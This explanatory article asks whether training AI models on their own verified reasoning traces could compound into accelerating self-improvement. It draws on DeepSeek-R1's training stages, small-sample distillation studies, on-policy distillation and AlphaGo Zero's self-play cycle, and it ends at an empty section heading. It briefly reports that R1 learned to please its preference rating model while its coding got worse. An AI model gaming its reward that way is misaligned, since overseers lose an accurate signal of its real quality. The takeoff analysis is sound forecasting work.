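# Training AI on its own reasoning: does distillation create a compounding loop in AI takeoff?

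## What are reasoning traces, and why might training on them speed AI up?

A reasoning trace is the step-by-step text that a language model writes before its final answer. Since late 2024, the leading AI developers have trained models to write long traces because longer reasoning tends to produce better answers, especially in mathematics and programming. A developer can also keep the traces that led to correct answers and train another model on them, perhaps a cheaper copy or the company's next flagship. If that flagship then writes better traces, and training on those produces an even better model, AI is improving AI with little new human invention. Forecasters of AI progress need to know whether this loop would accelerate or soon stop producing gains.

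### How developers train a language model

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pre-training, an algorithm adjusts the weights as the network processes a huge amount of text, so that the network gradually gets better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of a word). The resulting model has broad knowledge and can continue any text, but it follows instructions unreliably. Post-training is everything the developer does afterwards to refine the model's behaviour and add skills. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes a full post-training recipe, which few companies publish. The researchers first trained the model to imitate good answers, then to favour better answers over worse ones, and finally applied a method they named reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

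In RLVR the model attempts a problem and earns a reward only if a verifier accepts the answer. A verifier is whatever decides that an output is good. For a sum it can be a known answer, for a computer program a suite of tests, for a formal proof a proof checker. For an essay there may be nothing better than another model's verdict. As *DéjàQ* (2026) sets out the method, training adjusts the model so that this quantity is as large as possible on average:

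r(x, y) − β · D(model, reference model)

In this formula, x is the problem and y is the model's written attempt. The reward r is 1 if the verifier accepts the attempt and 0 otherwise. D measures how far the model's probabilities have drifted from those of a reference model, typically the same model before this stage of training, and β sets how heavily that drift is penalized. The formula contains no score for intermediate steps, so training reinforces any style of working that raises the rate of accepted answers.

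The gains are mainly on tasks that have a verifier. The largest Tülu 3 model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 59.9% before RLVR to 67.3% after it, while its score on a broad knowledge test rose only from 86.6% to 87.0%. Part of the MATH gain made up for a loss in the preceding stage of training, which had lowered the score from 63.4%.

A reasoning model is a language model whose developer has pushed this much further, until it routinely writes long traces. OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, was the first to become widely known. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) reproduces the chart released with o1, which shows that accuracy on a hard mathematics contest rose both with the computing OpenAI spent on reinforcement learning and with the computing the finished model spent on each question. The second effect is amplification, which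 means getting better answers from a fixed model by spending more computing per question. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists longer reasoning and sampling several responses among the ways to do this.

### One problem, four attempts

Take the question of how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or by 5. The answer is 47. Suppose that a model writes four attempts:

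- It counts 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, adds them and answers 53. Numbers such as 15 and 30 have gone in twice.
- It subtracts the numbers that went in twice, but finds only five of them, and answers 48.
- It treats "or" as "and" and answers 6.
- It lists 15, 30, 45, 60, 75 and 90, subtracts all six from 53 and answers 47.

The verifier compares each answer with 47, rejects three and accepts one. The developer can then use RLVR, in which the accepted attempt earns 1, the rest earn 0, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make working like the accepted attempt more likely and working like the failures less likely. Alternatively, the developer can discard the failures and save the question and the accepted trace as text that any model can learn to predict token by token. This filtering is called rejection sampling. Distillation means training one model (the student) on the outputs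 of another model or system (the teacher).

The model alone was right one time in four. With four tries and a verifier, it got the question right but used four times as much compute. Training on accepted traces is attractive because a student that learns from many thousands of them, drawn from many different problems, may learn to answer correctly on its first try, using only the compute of a single try.

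Even this small example has two weak points. Somebody had to know that the answer was 47, and a verifier that checks only the final number would also have accepted a trace with an unsound method. For example, a trace could multiply 100 by 2/3 and by 4/5 to get 53.33, round that to 53, and subtract it from 100. This gives 47, but the same method gives 4 for the numbers from 1 to 8, when the right count is 3.

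### Gwern Branwen's argument

In January 2025 Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist widely read by AI researchers, wrote that a company gains much of the value of a reasoning model such as o1 by using it as a source of training data for its successor, rather than by selling access to it. In the passage, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reposted, Branwen argued that every problem o1 solves becomes a training example for its successor, o3. Even a session that reaches several dead ends before the answer is useful, because the developer can cut the dead ends and train o3 on the clean solution.

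He argues that amplifying a model with extra computing per question improves its results quickly at first, but that the returns then flatten and only a better model brings further gains. By then, the amplified model has already written the data for training one. According to Forethought, studies of the trade-off suggest that ten times the computing per question often improves results as much as three to ten times the computing in pre-training. The amplified model's traces therefore resemble the output of a larger model that nobody has trained yet. A successor that learns from them starts its own search from a higher baseline.

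If that is right, a company might do best to keep its strongest model in the lab to generate training data, and sell smaller models distilled from it. Branwen relied largely on outside evidence, such as prices, release patterns and the upbeat mood of OpenAI's staff. A month later, Forethought mentioned the use of o1 to train o3 only as something people had suggested.

Branwen added a caveat that people repeat less often than his argument. Until gains in mathematics and code carry over to very different kinds of task, he wrote, o1-style training might resemble reinforcement learning from human feedback, an older method that trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Both would give a surprising one-time rise in test scores, after which progress returns to its usual pace. He leaned towards expecting a plateau. The rules of Go determine who won every game, but a proof checker can't determine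 whether a theorem was worth proving, only whether it is valid.

### Three practices under one name

The word "distillation" covers at least three practices, and they bear differently on Branwen's argument.

Distillation most often means that a strong model teaches a weaker one. Lambert, in *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods*, distinguishes an older technical sense from the looser current one. In the technical sense, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which hold more information than the single token the teacher wrote. In the current sense, the student only has to train on the teacher's text, as when the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained several small models on traces from its R1 reasoning model. Either way, the student becomes cheap for its ability or catches up with a rival, but the strongest existing model doesn't improve.

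A model can also train on its own amplified outputs. Lambert points out that at the frontier there is no stronger model to learn from, so the teacher has to be the same model with some advantage, such as more attempts, a search or a hint. In the cycle Forethought describes for language models, a developer amplifies a model, M0, and trains M1 to give directly the answers that M0 reached only through long working. The developer then amplifies M1 and repeats. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero reached superhuman play through such a cycle in 2017. Lambert gives a current example from Cursor, a maker of programming tools, which had a judge check its Composer 2.5 model's attempts for common bugs. Where the judge found one, it inserted a hint into the text, and Cursor then trained the model to produce the same output without the hint.

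Branwen had in mind using one model's outputs to train a stronger successor. The successor may also be larger or better designed, so the traces need not account for the whole improvement. In one version that Forethought sketches, reasoning models generate proofs and programs until some are good enough, and the developer adds those to the pre-training data for the next base model.

Training on reasoning traces could compound only when a model trains on its own amplified outputs or helps train a stronger successor, because a successful round then leaves the developer with a better teacher than it had before. When a strong model teaches a weaker one, the student ends up at or below the teacher's level, so the next round has no better teacher. Some actual pipelines don't fit neatly into these categories. Lambert describes developers who train several specialist models, in mathematics or coding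 for instance, and distil them into one, as DeepSeek did for V4-Pro. Such a student might be weaker than each specialist in that specialist's field and still be the company's best all-round model.

### Takeoff models and the two loops

A takeoff model is a set of equations for how fast AI capabilities grow once AI contributes to its own development. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) model a loop in which human researchers and AI systems together make training more efficient. Efficiency and computing together determine how capable the next AI system is, and that system joins in the next round of research. They measure the strength of each link as an elasticity, the percentage change in an output that follows from a one per cent change in one input. If the combined feedback exceeds a threshold, growth speeds up without any increase in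 outside inputs such as staff or chips, which they call self-sustaining acceleration.

Software progress is the fall in the training compute needed to reach a given capability, whether through better algorithms or better data. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to match the pre-training performance of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5-fold a year. Effective compute multiplies the amount of hardware by this saving, so a developer with ten times the chips and methods that need a third of the compute has thirty times the effective compute. A software intelligence explosion would be a runaway rise in capability from software progress alone, with the stock of chips roughly constant.

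AI can contribute to software progress in two ways. In the research loop, better AI does more AI research, which finds better methods, which make better AI. In the data loop, better AI writes better training data, which makes better AI without anyone discovering a new method. If a developer banned all changes to its training code for a year, the research loop would stop immediately. The data loop could continue, because the developer could still run the newest model on a stock of problems, train the next model on the outputs the verifier accepts, and repeat with the same script.

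Parts of both loops already exist. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) cite Anthropic's report that its Claude models were writing over 80% of the company's merged code in May 2026, and that choosing research problems was still a bottleneck. Their survey of 1,250 papers separates work on models that generate their own training signal (340 papers) from work on AI that does research (139). They hold that the quality of the self-generated signal limits self-training, while automated research builds up from one system to the next. But they classified the papers using keyword rules and a single annotator, and a classification of the literature cannot establish that the loops would behave differently inside a company.

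Whether a loop exists matters less than whether its gains compound. METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, complains that some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback at all, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for AI that improves itself without people. If a first round of self-training yields 10 points on some scale, and each later round yields half as much as the one before, the total never passes 20. If each later round yields a fifth more than the one before, the total grows without limit. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses the difference as a reproduction number, like that of an epidemic, which compares the strength of the feedback with the growing difficulty of further progress. Progress can be fast while the number is below one, and the number can pass one before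 anyone sees an acceleration, so a run of impressive models is weak evidence of whether it is above one.

One can argue that a takeoff model doesn't need separate terms for the two loops, because software progress includes better data by definition, so a model fitted to its past rate already counts the data loop. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, suspects that most software progress might come from improvements in data quality. But that suspicion also supports using separate terms, because if better data caused much of past progress, a model that attributes that progress to researchers' ideas will mispredict what happens when AI takes over the researchers' jobs. The loops also have different limits, since research slows when ideas get harder to find or experiments run short of computing, while self-training slows when the developer runs out of problems with reliable verifiers.

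The data loop and the research loop may also depend on each other. Branwen wondered whether OpenAI meant to use self-training only until its models were very good at code and mathematics, then leave the rest to automated research. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that data shortages would slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it from accelerating. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports an objection from Tom Reed, a former researcher at the governance institute GovAI, that AI needs data to master AI research in the first place. If Reed is right, a weak data loop would slow the research loop too, and a takeoff model with a single term for both could not represent that delay.

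## How are reasoning traces turned into a new model?

Branwen was inferring OpenAI's methods from outside, but DeepSeek described its own in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the technical report on the reasoning model it released that January. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave a peer-reviewed version of the same account in September. R1 is far from the frontier now, but it remains the best-documented case of a company training a model on traces from its own earlier models.

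### How DeepSeek built R1

DeepSeek began with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pre-trained model with 671 billion weights, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. It applied RLVR to this model directly, without first training it on example solutions. For each question the model wrote 16 attempts. An attempt earned one reward for a correct answer and another for setting out its working and its answer in the required format. The algorithm then scored each attempt against the others on the same question:

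A = (r − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes an attempt more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. In the counting problem from the previous section, one attempt in four was right. Ignoring the format reward, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the right attempt scores +1.73 and each wrong one scores −0.58. If all four attempts had failed, or all four had succeeded, every reward would equal the mean and the model would learn nothing from the problem. RLVR therefore needs problems that the model can already solve some of the time.

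Training ran for 10,400 steps of 512 attempts each, or about 5.3 million attempts. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a hard American school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek named the resulting model R1-Zero. Its traces grew longer during training, and words associated with checking one's work, such as "wait" and "mistake", became five to seven times as frequent, although nobody had given the model examples of such checking at this stage. However, DeepSeek acknowledges that the base model's pre-training text was rich in mathematics and code, and that some of the web pages in it contained answers written by OpenAI's models.

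R1-Zero wrote traces that were hard to read and that mixed English with Chinese, and it was weak at ordinary writing. So DeepSeek used it as a source of training data for a more usable model, in four stages:

1. DeepSeek gave R1-Zero thousands of questions, sampled several traces for each and kept the readable ones with correct answers. Human annotators and DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary chat model, rewrote these in a conversational style. DeepSeek then trained V3-Base to imitate the results, a step known as supervised fine-tuning. This produced a checkpoint (a saved intermediate version) called Dev1.
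2. It applied RLVR to Dev1, with an extra reward for keeping to one language, and got Dev2.
3. By rejection sampling from Dev2, it collected about 600,000 reasoning samples. It added about 200,000 on other tasks, such as writing and translation, and fine-tuned V3-Base afresh on the whole set. This gave Dev3.
4. It applied a last round of reinforcement learning to Dev3 and got R1. In the final 400 of 1,700 steps this round also rewarded answers that a model of human preferences rated highly. DeepSeek kept that part short because the model learned to please the rating model while its programming got worse.

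The table shows percentage scores at each stage. CNMO is a Chinese mathematics olympiad, GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench is a collection of programming contest problems. In AlpacaEval, another language model compares answers to everyday requests.

| Test | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
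| CNMO 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

DeepSeek thus ran a short data loop within a single project, twice using traces from one of its reasoning models to train another. Both times the new model started again from V3-Base, so it could inherit from its predecessor only through the text of the traces.

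After training on R1-Zero's traces, Dev1 scored lower than R1-Zero on two math benchmarks, by 19 points on AIME and 30 on CNMO. DeepSeek attributes this to the small dataset. After training on Dev2's traces, Dev3 scored four points higher than Dev2 on AIME, and higher by about one point or less on GPQA and LiveCodeBench. A student can surpass its teacher because it learns only from the attempts that the verifier accepted, while the teacher's average includes its failures. But the gain is small, AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and Dev3 also learned from the 200,000 other samples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the traces.

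R1 ended two points above R1-Zero on AIME but well below it on CNMO and GPQA. Its large gains were in programming and everyday requests. DeepSeek's loop turned an uneven model into a good product, but on the hardest mathematics and science it mostly recovered ability that the first transfer had lost. Two transfers are also too few to show whether the gains from further rounds would grow or shrink. Testing that requires experiments with repeated self-training.

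The final dataset held 804,745 samples averaging 5,355 tokens, or about 4.3 billion tokens in total. V3-Base had processed 14.8 trillion tokens in pre-training, so the dataset that turned it into a reasoning model was about 0.03% as large. Three quarters of the samples were mathematics and code, where DeepSeek could check the answers. DeepSeek had left mathematical proofs out of its reinforcement learning problems because it could not reliably check whether they were correct.

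### Six students and one control

DeepSeek also fine-tuned six smaller models on the same 800,000 samples, four from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family. None received reinforcement learning afterwards. The technical report's appendix on distillation describes the samples as R1's output, but the section on data collection traces the reasoning samples to Dev2, so R1 and the six smaller models all learned from Dev2's reasoning.

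As a control, DeepSeek applied RLVR directly to Qwen2.5-32B, the base model of one of the students, for more than 10,000 steps. The table compares the results, in per cent, with those of Dev2 and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that doesn't write long traces. MATH-500 is a sample of 500 problems from MATH.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
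| Qwen 1.5B, distilled | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 7B, distilled | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Llama 8B, distilled | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen 14B, distilled | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen 32B, distilled | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama 70B, distilled | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen 32B, direct RLVR | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Dev2 (the teacher) | 74.0 | 95.9 | 70.7 | 63.5 |

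The smallest student, with 1.5 billion weights, beat GPT-4o at mathematics by a wide margin but did much worse than it on science questions and programming. Training on traces seems to teach a way of working better than it teaches knowledge. No student matched Dev2 on any of the four tests. Dev3, which had the same training data and a base model about twenty times the size of the 32B student's, beat Dev2 on three of them. How much a student gains from a set of traces evidently depends on what it learned in pre-training.

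Qwen2.5-32B scored 72.6% on AIME after distillation and 47.0% after direct reinforcement learning. The lower score is about level with QwQ-32B-Preview, Alibaba's earlier reasoning model of the same size, so DeepSeek's reinforcement learning run was not unusually weak. DeepSeek concludes that training small models with large-scale reinforcement learning takes enormous computing power and may still not match distillation.

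DeepSeek adds that going beyond "the boundaries of human intelligence" may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning. This claim is about exceeding human intelligence, and DeepSeek did not test whether a distilled student could overtake its teacher. It expected reinforcement learning to substantially improve the students but left that experiment to others.

For a company that already has a much stronger model, the comparison shows that distillation is the better choice. It is weaker evidence for the data loop than it appears, because the 32B student's score includes the benefit of reinforcement learning that somebody first had to carry out on a model with 671 billion weights. A developer at the frontier has no stronger model to learn from, and the one recipe tested in the control achieved much less at this size without a teacher.

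A likely reason for the gap is that reinforcement learning can only reinforce what a model happens to write. Early in the project, DeepSeek tried RLVR on base models with 7 and 16 billion weights and saw no meaningful improvement on AIME. The models began to repeat themselves as their answers got longer. V3-Base wrote enough good attempts for the algorithm to reinforce, and the resulting traces gave the smaller models solutions they would rarely have found on their own.

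Size isn't an absolute barrier, though. DeepSeek also trained Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released before o1, so its pre-training text probably contained no reasoning model's traces. After about 10,000 steps it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. *LIMR* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning can work particularly well for smaller models when data are scarce, if the problems are carefully chosen. In its experiments, 1,389 selected problems worked as well as the full set of 8,523, or better.

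### How few traces are enough?

Some student models need far fewer samples than the 800,000 DeepSeek used. *s1* (2025) fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on 1,000 traces from Google's Gemini 2.0, and the student nearly matched its teacher on AIME 2024. *LIMO* (2025) used 817 samples to train a model that scored 57.1% on AIME and 94.8% on MATH. The paper also reports a lead of 40.5 percentage points over models trained on a hundred times as much data.

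At the average length of DeepSeek's mathematics traces, 817 traces would total about 5 million tokens, roughly a three-millionth of V3-Base's pre-training text. That seems too little to teach a language model competition mathematics from scratch. *LIMO* proposes that the model already has the knowledge from pre-training, and that a few well-chosen examples can activate it by demonstrating how to use it at length. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) similarly interprets the 1,000-sample result as a sign that reasoning ability is latent in the pre-trained weights. Guo and colleagues reach a similar view from reinforcement learning. They argue that the pre-trained model already has the potential, and that releasing it takes hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing.

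One of the *s1* experiments fits this explanation. When the fine-tuned model was about to stop reasoning, the researchers suppressed the marker that ends the trace and inserted the word "Wait" to make it continue. Accuracy on AIME rose although the weights hadn't changed, so some of the model's errors evidently came from stopping too early. The gain leveled off after about six extensions, and too many sent the model into repetitive loops.

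Still, activation may account for only part of the benefit of training on traces. LIMO's 57.1% is about 15 points below the score of DeepSeek's distilled 32B model, which was trained on about a thousand times as many samples. *s1* calls it an open question whether 1,000 samples could match a model trained on 800 times as many. The model might learn new techniques from the extra samples, or it might learn to use existing ones more reliably. We can't tell which from a test score, because when each model gets a single try, one that solves a problem once in fifty attempts looks much the same as one that can't solve it at all.

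If traces mainly bring out ability the model gained in pre-training, the first round of the data loop should give a large jump and later rounds much less, because the base model has only so much unused ability. A student's forty-point gain from 817 traces would then be no reason to expect another forty from the next 817. For gains to compound, later rounds would have to add ability that wasn't in the base model, or use a new base model with more to bring out.

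Researchers outside the large companies have since built much bigger collections. Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-1 Release* (2025) offered two million R1 traces in mathematics, coding and science. Volunteers generated the traces on their own hardware, and task-specific verifiers checked them. The company, which organises AI training across scattered computers, fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights on 900,000 selected traces. It also paired right and wrong answers to the same problem so that the wrong ones could be used in training too. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, took an earlier release of the collection in his newsletter Import AI (2025) as proof that R1 had made such datasets easy for anyone to produce. By July, Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025) had added four million verified traces, with more than 1,250 graphics processors contributing over three days.

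The strongest model is not always the best teacher. *OpenThoughts* (2025) compared students trained on traces that several teachers had generated under the same settings. Students of QwQ-32B outperformed students of R1 by an average of 1.9% in code and 2.6% in mathematics, even though R1 itself beat QwQ-32B on most measures, including by 8% on GPQA Diamond and by 23% on JEEBench, a set of Indian engineering entrance questions. *OpenThoughts* doesn't establish why, but QwQ-32B's traces may have been easier for a student of modest size to imitate. Researchers modeling takeoff therefore cannot simply assume that a better AI model writes better training data.

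Training on traces can also prepare a model for reinforcement learning rather than replace that step. In *Distributed Training in the Inference-Time-Compute Paradigm* (2025), Prime Intellect reports that fine-tuning a model of 7 billion weights on traces before reinforcement learning let it match the best earlier model of that size in a tenth of the training time. This order has become common. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning on selected traces, then added reinforcement learning to produce Phi-4-reasoning-plus. The combination matters more for compounding than distillation alone because, after learning from the teacher, the student searches for solutions the teacher didn't write.

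### When the student writes and the teacher scores

In everything described so far, the student imitates finished text. Training lowers a quantity called the cross-entropy:

− Σₜ log p_student(yₜ | cₜ), averaged over traces y that the teacher wrote

Here yₜ is the token at position t, cₜ is the question together with everything written before that token, and p_student is the probability the student assigns to the token. The sum is small when the student assigns a high probability to each of the teacher's tokens.

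The weakness of this method is that the student practises only on the teacher's text. When it later works alone and makes an error that the teacher would not have made, it is in a situation that its training never covered, and one error can lead to the next. In on-policy distillation the student writes the attempt itself and the teacher scores every token of it. ("Policy" is the usual word in reinforcement learning for the model in training.) The quantity to lower is now:

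Σₜ [log p_student(yₜ | cₜ) − log p_teacher(yₜ | cₜ)], averaged over traces y that the student wrote

This average is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the student's behaviour differs from the teacher's, weighting each output by how likely the student is to produce it.

Suppose a student model working on the counting problem has added 33 and 20 and is about to give 53 as its answer. It gives the next token, "So", a probability of 0.5. The teacher model gives "So" only 0.05, because it would normally subtract the numbers counted twice before answering. The penalty for the token is the difference between the natural logarithms of these probabilities, log(0.5/0.05), or about 2.3. This is a large penalty, and it applies where the reasoning went wrong. Where the two models agree, the penalty is close to zero. RLVR would have given the whole attempt a single 0, without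 identifying the faulty step.

The two objectives also affect a weak student differently. Cross-entropy penalises the student for assigning low probability to any method the teacher uses, so a small model may spread its probability over methods it cannot carry through. The reverse divergence penalises the student for writing text to which the teacher assigns low probability, so the student can concentrate on one method it can manage. Fixed traces are easy to store and reuse, while on-policy distillation requires running the teacher throughout training and having access to its token probabilities as well as its text. A company can therefore easily use on-policy distillation with its own models as teachers, but would find it difficult with a rival's.

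Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes training smaller models first on fixed outputs from larger ones and then with on-policy distillation. After the first stage, the model with 8 billion weights scored 55.0% on AIME 2024. Continuing with reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6%, while continuing with on-policy distillation instead raised it to 74.4% with about a tenth of the computing time. Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, later reported a similar result in *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), where a student model from the Qwen3 family went from 60% to 70%.

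Alibaba also counted how many of the 30 problems the model solved at least once in 64 attempts, which helps show whether training adds ability or only brings out what the model already had. Reinforcement learning left the share at 90.0%, and on-policy distillation raised it to 93.3%. The team took this as a sign that a teacher can expand the range of problems a student can solve, though the difference is only one problem.

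On its own, on-policy distillation can pass on the teacher's ability but can't add to it, whereas training on accepted traces can. On-policy distillation minimizes the reverse divergence, which reaches its minimum of zero only when student and teacher behave identically. If the teacher solves a problem in 60% of attempts, a student that fits this objective perfectly also solves it in 60%, and a student that had found a better method would be pushed back towards the teacher's. A student that perfectly imitated only the accepted traces would solve the problem every time, because the verifier has added information that the teacher lacked. How far this improvement carries over to new problems is a separate question.

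Specialisation can also give the teacher the advantage it needs, as hints like Cursor's do. For DeepSeek-V3.2, at the end of 2025, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models from one base model, in fields such as mathematics, programming and web search. Each specialist generated training data in its own field, and a single general model learned from all of it. The general model was slightly weaker than each specialist in that specialist's field until a further round of reinforcement learning closed the gap. In its report on MiMo-V2-Flash, the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi describes an on-policy version, in which the student attempts problems of every kind and the teacher for the relevant field scores each attempt.

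Merging specialists avoids a problem seen in R1-Zero, where heavy training on mathematics and code left the model poor at other things. It also allows the loop to repeat, since the merged model can be the starting point for the next set of specialists. Xiaomi presents this as a route to continuing self-improvement. In such a cycle, the specialists would gain new abilities through reinforcement learning, and distillation would combine those abilities in one model. The pace would depend on how much each specialist can still gain from the problems and verifiers in its field.

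## What did AlphaGo Zero's cycle of search and training achieve?

AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind announced in October 2017, is the main precedent for the idea that a language model could keep improving by training on its own work. It began by placing stones at random and within weeks played far better than any human, without learning from human games. It went through its cycle of search and training about a thousand times. In the comparable process for R1, DeepSeek passed reasoning traces from one model to the next only twice.

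In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. No computer can check all possible continuations, so a strong player needs good instincts about which moves to consider and must also be able to look ahead.

### How the cycle worked

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a single neural network with two outputs. For any position it gives a probability p for each possible move and an estimate v of who will win, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The weights start out random, so at first both outputs are worthless. The cycle has four steps:

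1. The program searches ahead from the current position, using the network to decide which moves to examine and to judge the positions they lead to.
2. It plays the move that the search favours, and continues like this, playing both sides, until the game ends and the rules determine the winner.
3. Training adjusts the network so that p moves closer to the search's conclusions and v moves closer to the actual result.
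4. The improved network goes back into the search, which now plays better and produces better games to learn from.

The search in step 1 is called Monte Carlo tree search. For each move of the game it runs 1,600 simulations, which take about 0.4 seconds in total. A simulation follows one line of play until it reaches a position that the search has not yet examined, and the network evaluates that position. At each point along the way, the simulation takes the move m with the highest value of

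Q(m) + k · p(m) · √N / (1 + n(m))

Q(m) is the average of the network's estimates for the positions the search has reached through m. N counts all visits to moves from this position, n(m) counts the visits to m alone, and k is a constant. The search tries moves with a high p early, but if the positions beyond a move look bad, its Q falls and later simulations try other moves. At the end, each move's share of the visits becomes its probability in a new set, π, which is usually much better than p.

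Training then lowers this quantity:

(z − v)² − Σ π(m) log p(m) + c · ‖θ‖²

Here z is the result of the game, 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The first term penalises a wrong estimate of the winner. The second is the cross-entropy between the search's probabilities and the network's. The third penalises large values in θ, the network's weights, which makes the network less likely to memorise particular games.

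Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 0.8 and move B 0.2, and its value estimate v is 0.4. The search runs 400 simulations on A and 1,200 on B, so π is 0.25 for A and 0.75 for B, and the player goes on to lose. The first term of the loss is (−1 − 0.4)², or 1.96. The second is 1.26, and would be 0.56 if the network's probabilities had matched π. Training therefore lowers the network's value estimates for positions like this one and raises the probability it gives B before any search.

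Like the teacher in on-policy distillation, AlphaGo Zero's search supplies a target for every step, not just a score for the whole attempt. But here the teacher is the student network aided by search, so it can pass on moves that the network alone would not have chosen. To guard against bad rounds of training, DeepMind tested the newest network against the current best in 400 games every 1,000 training steps, and used the new network to generate data only if it won more than 55% of them.

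### Results from two training runs

AlphaGo Zero's best-known results come from two separate training runs. The first lasted three days and 4.9 million games. Within 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that had trained for months and beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. After 72 hours, it won a match against AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0, using four of Google's AI chips to AlphaGo Lee's 48.

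The second run started again from random play with a network twice as deep, and lasted 40 days and 29 million games. DeepMind then rated the resulting program against earlier versions on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games. Programs that used search had five seconds per move.

| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master, which started from human games | 4,858 |
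| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |

The last row shows how much ability the cycle had moved into the network's weights. The network played its most probable move without searching ahead, and its rating came within 90 points of AlphaGo Fan's, which searched ahead using 176 graphics processors. Forethought considers the network's rating of 3,055 to be roughly the level of a human professional.

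DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on human games. That network played better at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours. AlphaGo Zero did so even though its own network was worse at predicting professionals' moves (49.0% correct, compared with 54.3%). In Go, data from the program's own search became more useful than data from people.

The 100–0 score against AlphaGo Lee overstates the effect of the cycle, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design, which human researchers had contributed. When Silver and colleagues trained several designs on the same set of games, a newer type of layer added over 600 Elo points, and merging two networks into one added roughly another 600. The progress within each run is clearer evidence of the cycle's effect, because AlphaGo Zero improved from random play to superhuman strength with no change in design and no human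 intervention.

### Expert iteration and amplification

Two other groups arrived at the same idea independently. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, call it expert iteration. A slow tree search, the "expert", finds good moves. A fast neural network, the "apprentice", learns to imitate them and then guides the expert's next search. They used about a hundred-thousandth of AlphaGo Zero's computing to test the method on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board.

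The researchers also tested how much a trained network helps the search. They first trained a network to imitate a plain search of 10,000 simulations per move, then put it inside the same search. The combination won 97% of games against the plain search. The network made the search about half as fast, but giving the plain search twice as many simulations raised its win rate only to 56%. As the cycle continued, later apprentices, which were fast networks playing without search, comfortably beat the slower, search-based experts from earlier in training. Adding search to an apprentice then produced the next expert. Any compounding data loop needs this step, in which the system being trained overtakes the one it learned from and becomes the basis for the next.

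Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, had been developing a more general version of this cycle. In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, posted the day after DeepMind's announcement, he describes how a developer can amplify a weak model by calling it many times to produce a better judgment than one call could give. The developer trains the model to reach that judgment directly, then amplifies the improved model. Tree search is one way to amplify a model. A developer can also let it think for longer, or have copies of it break a question into parts and answer each one.

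Christiano wanted a way to train AI on tasks too complicated for people to judge. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed building a training signal for hard problems by combining answers to easier ones. This removes the need for a final score, but also the safeguard that such a score provides. In the comments on Christiano's post, Charlie Steiner pointed out that somebody eventually wins a game of Go, which keeps the network's predictions tied to reality. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero was "better-grounded" than his scheme in general, and more likely to be stable.

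### Why the climb levelled off

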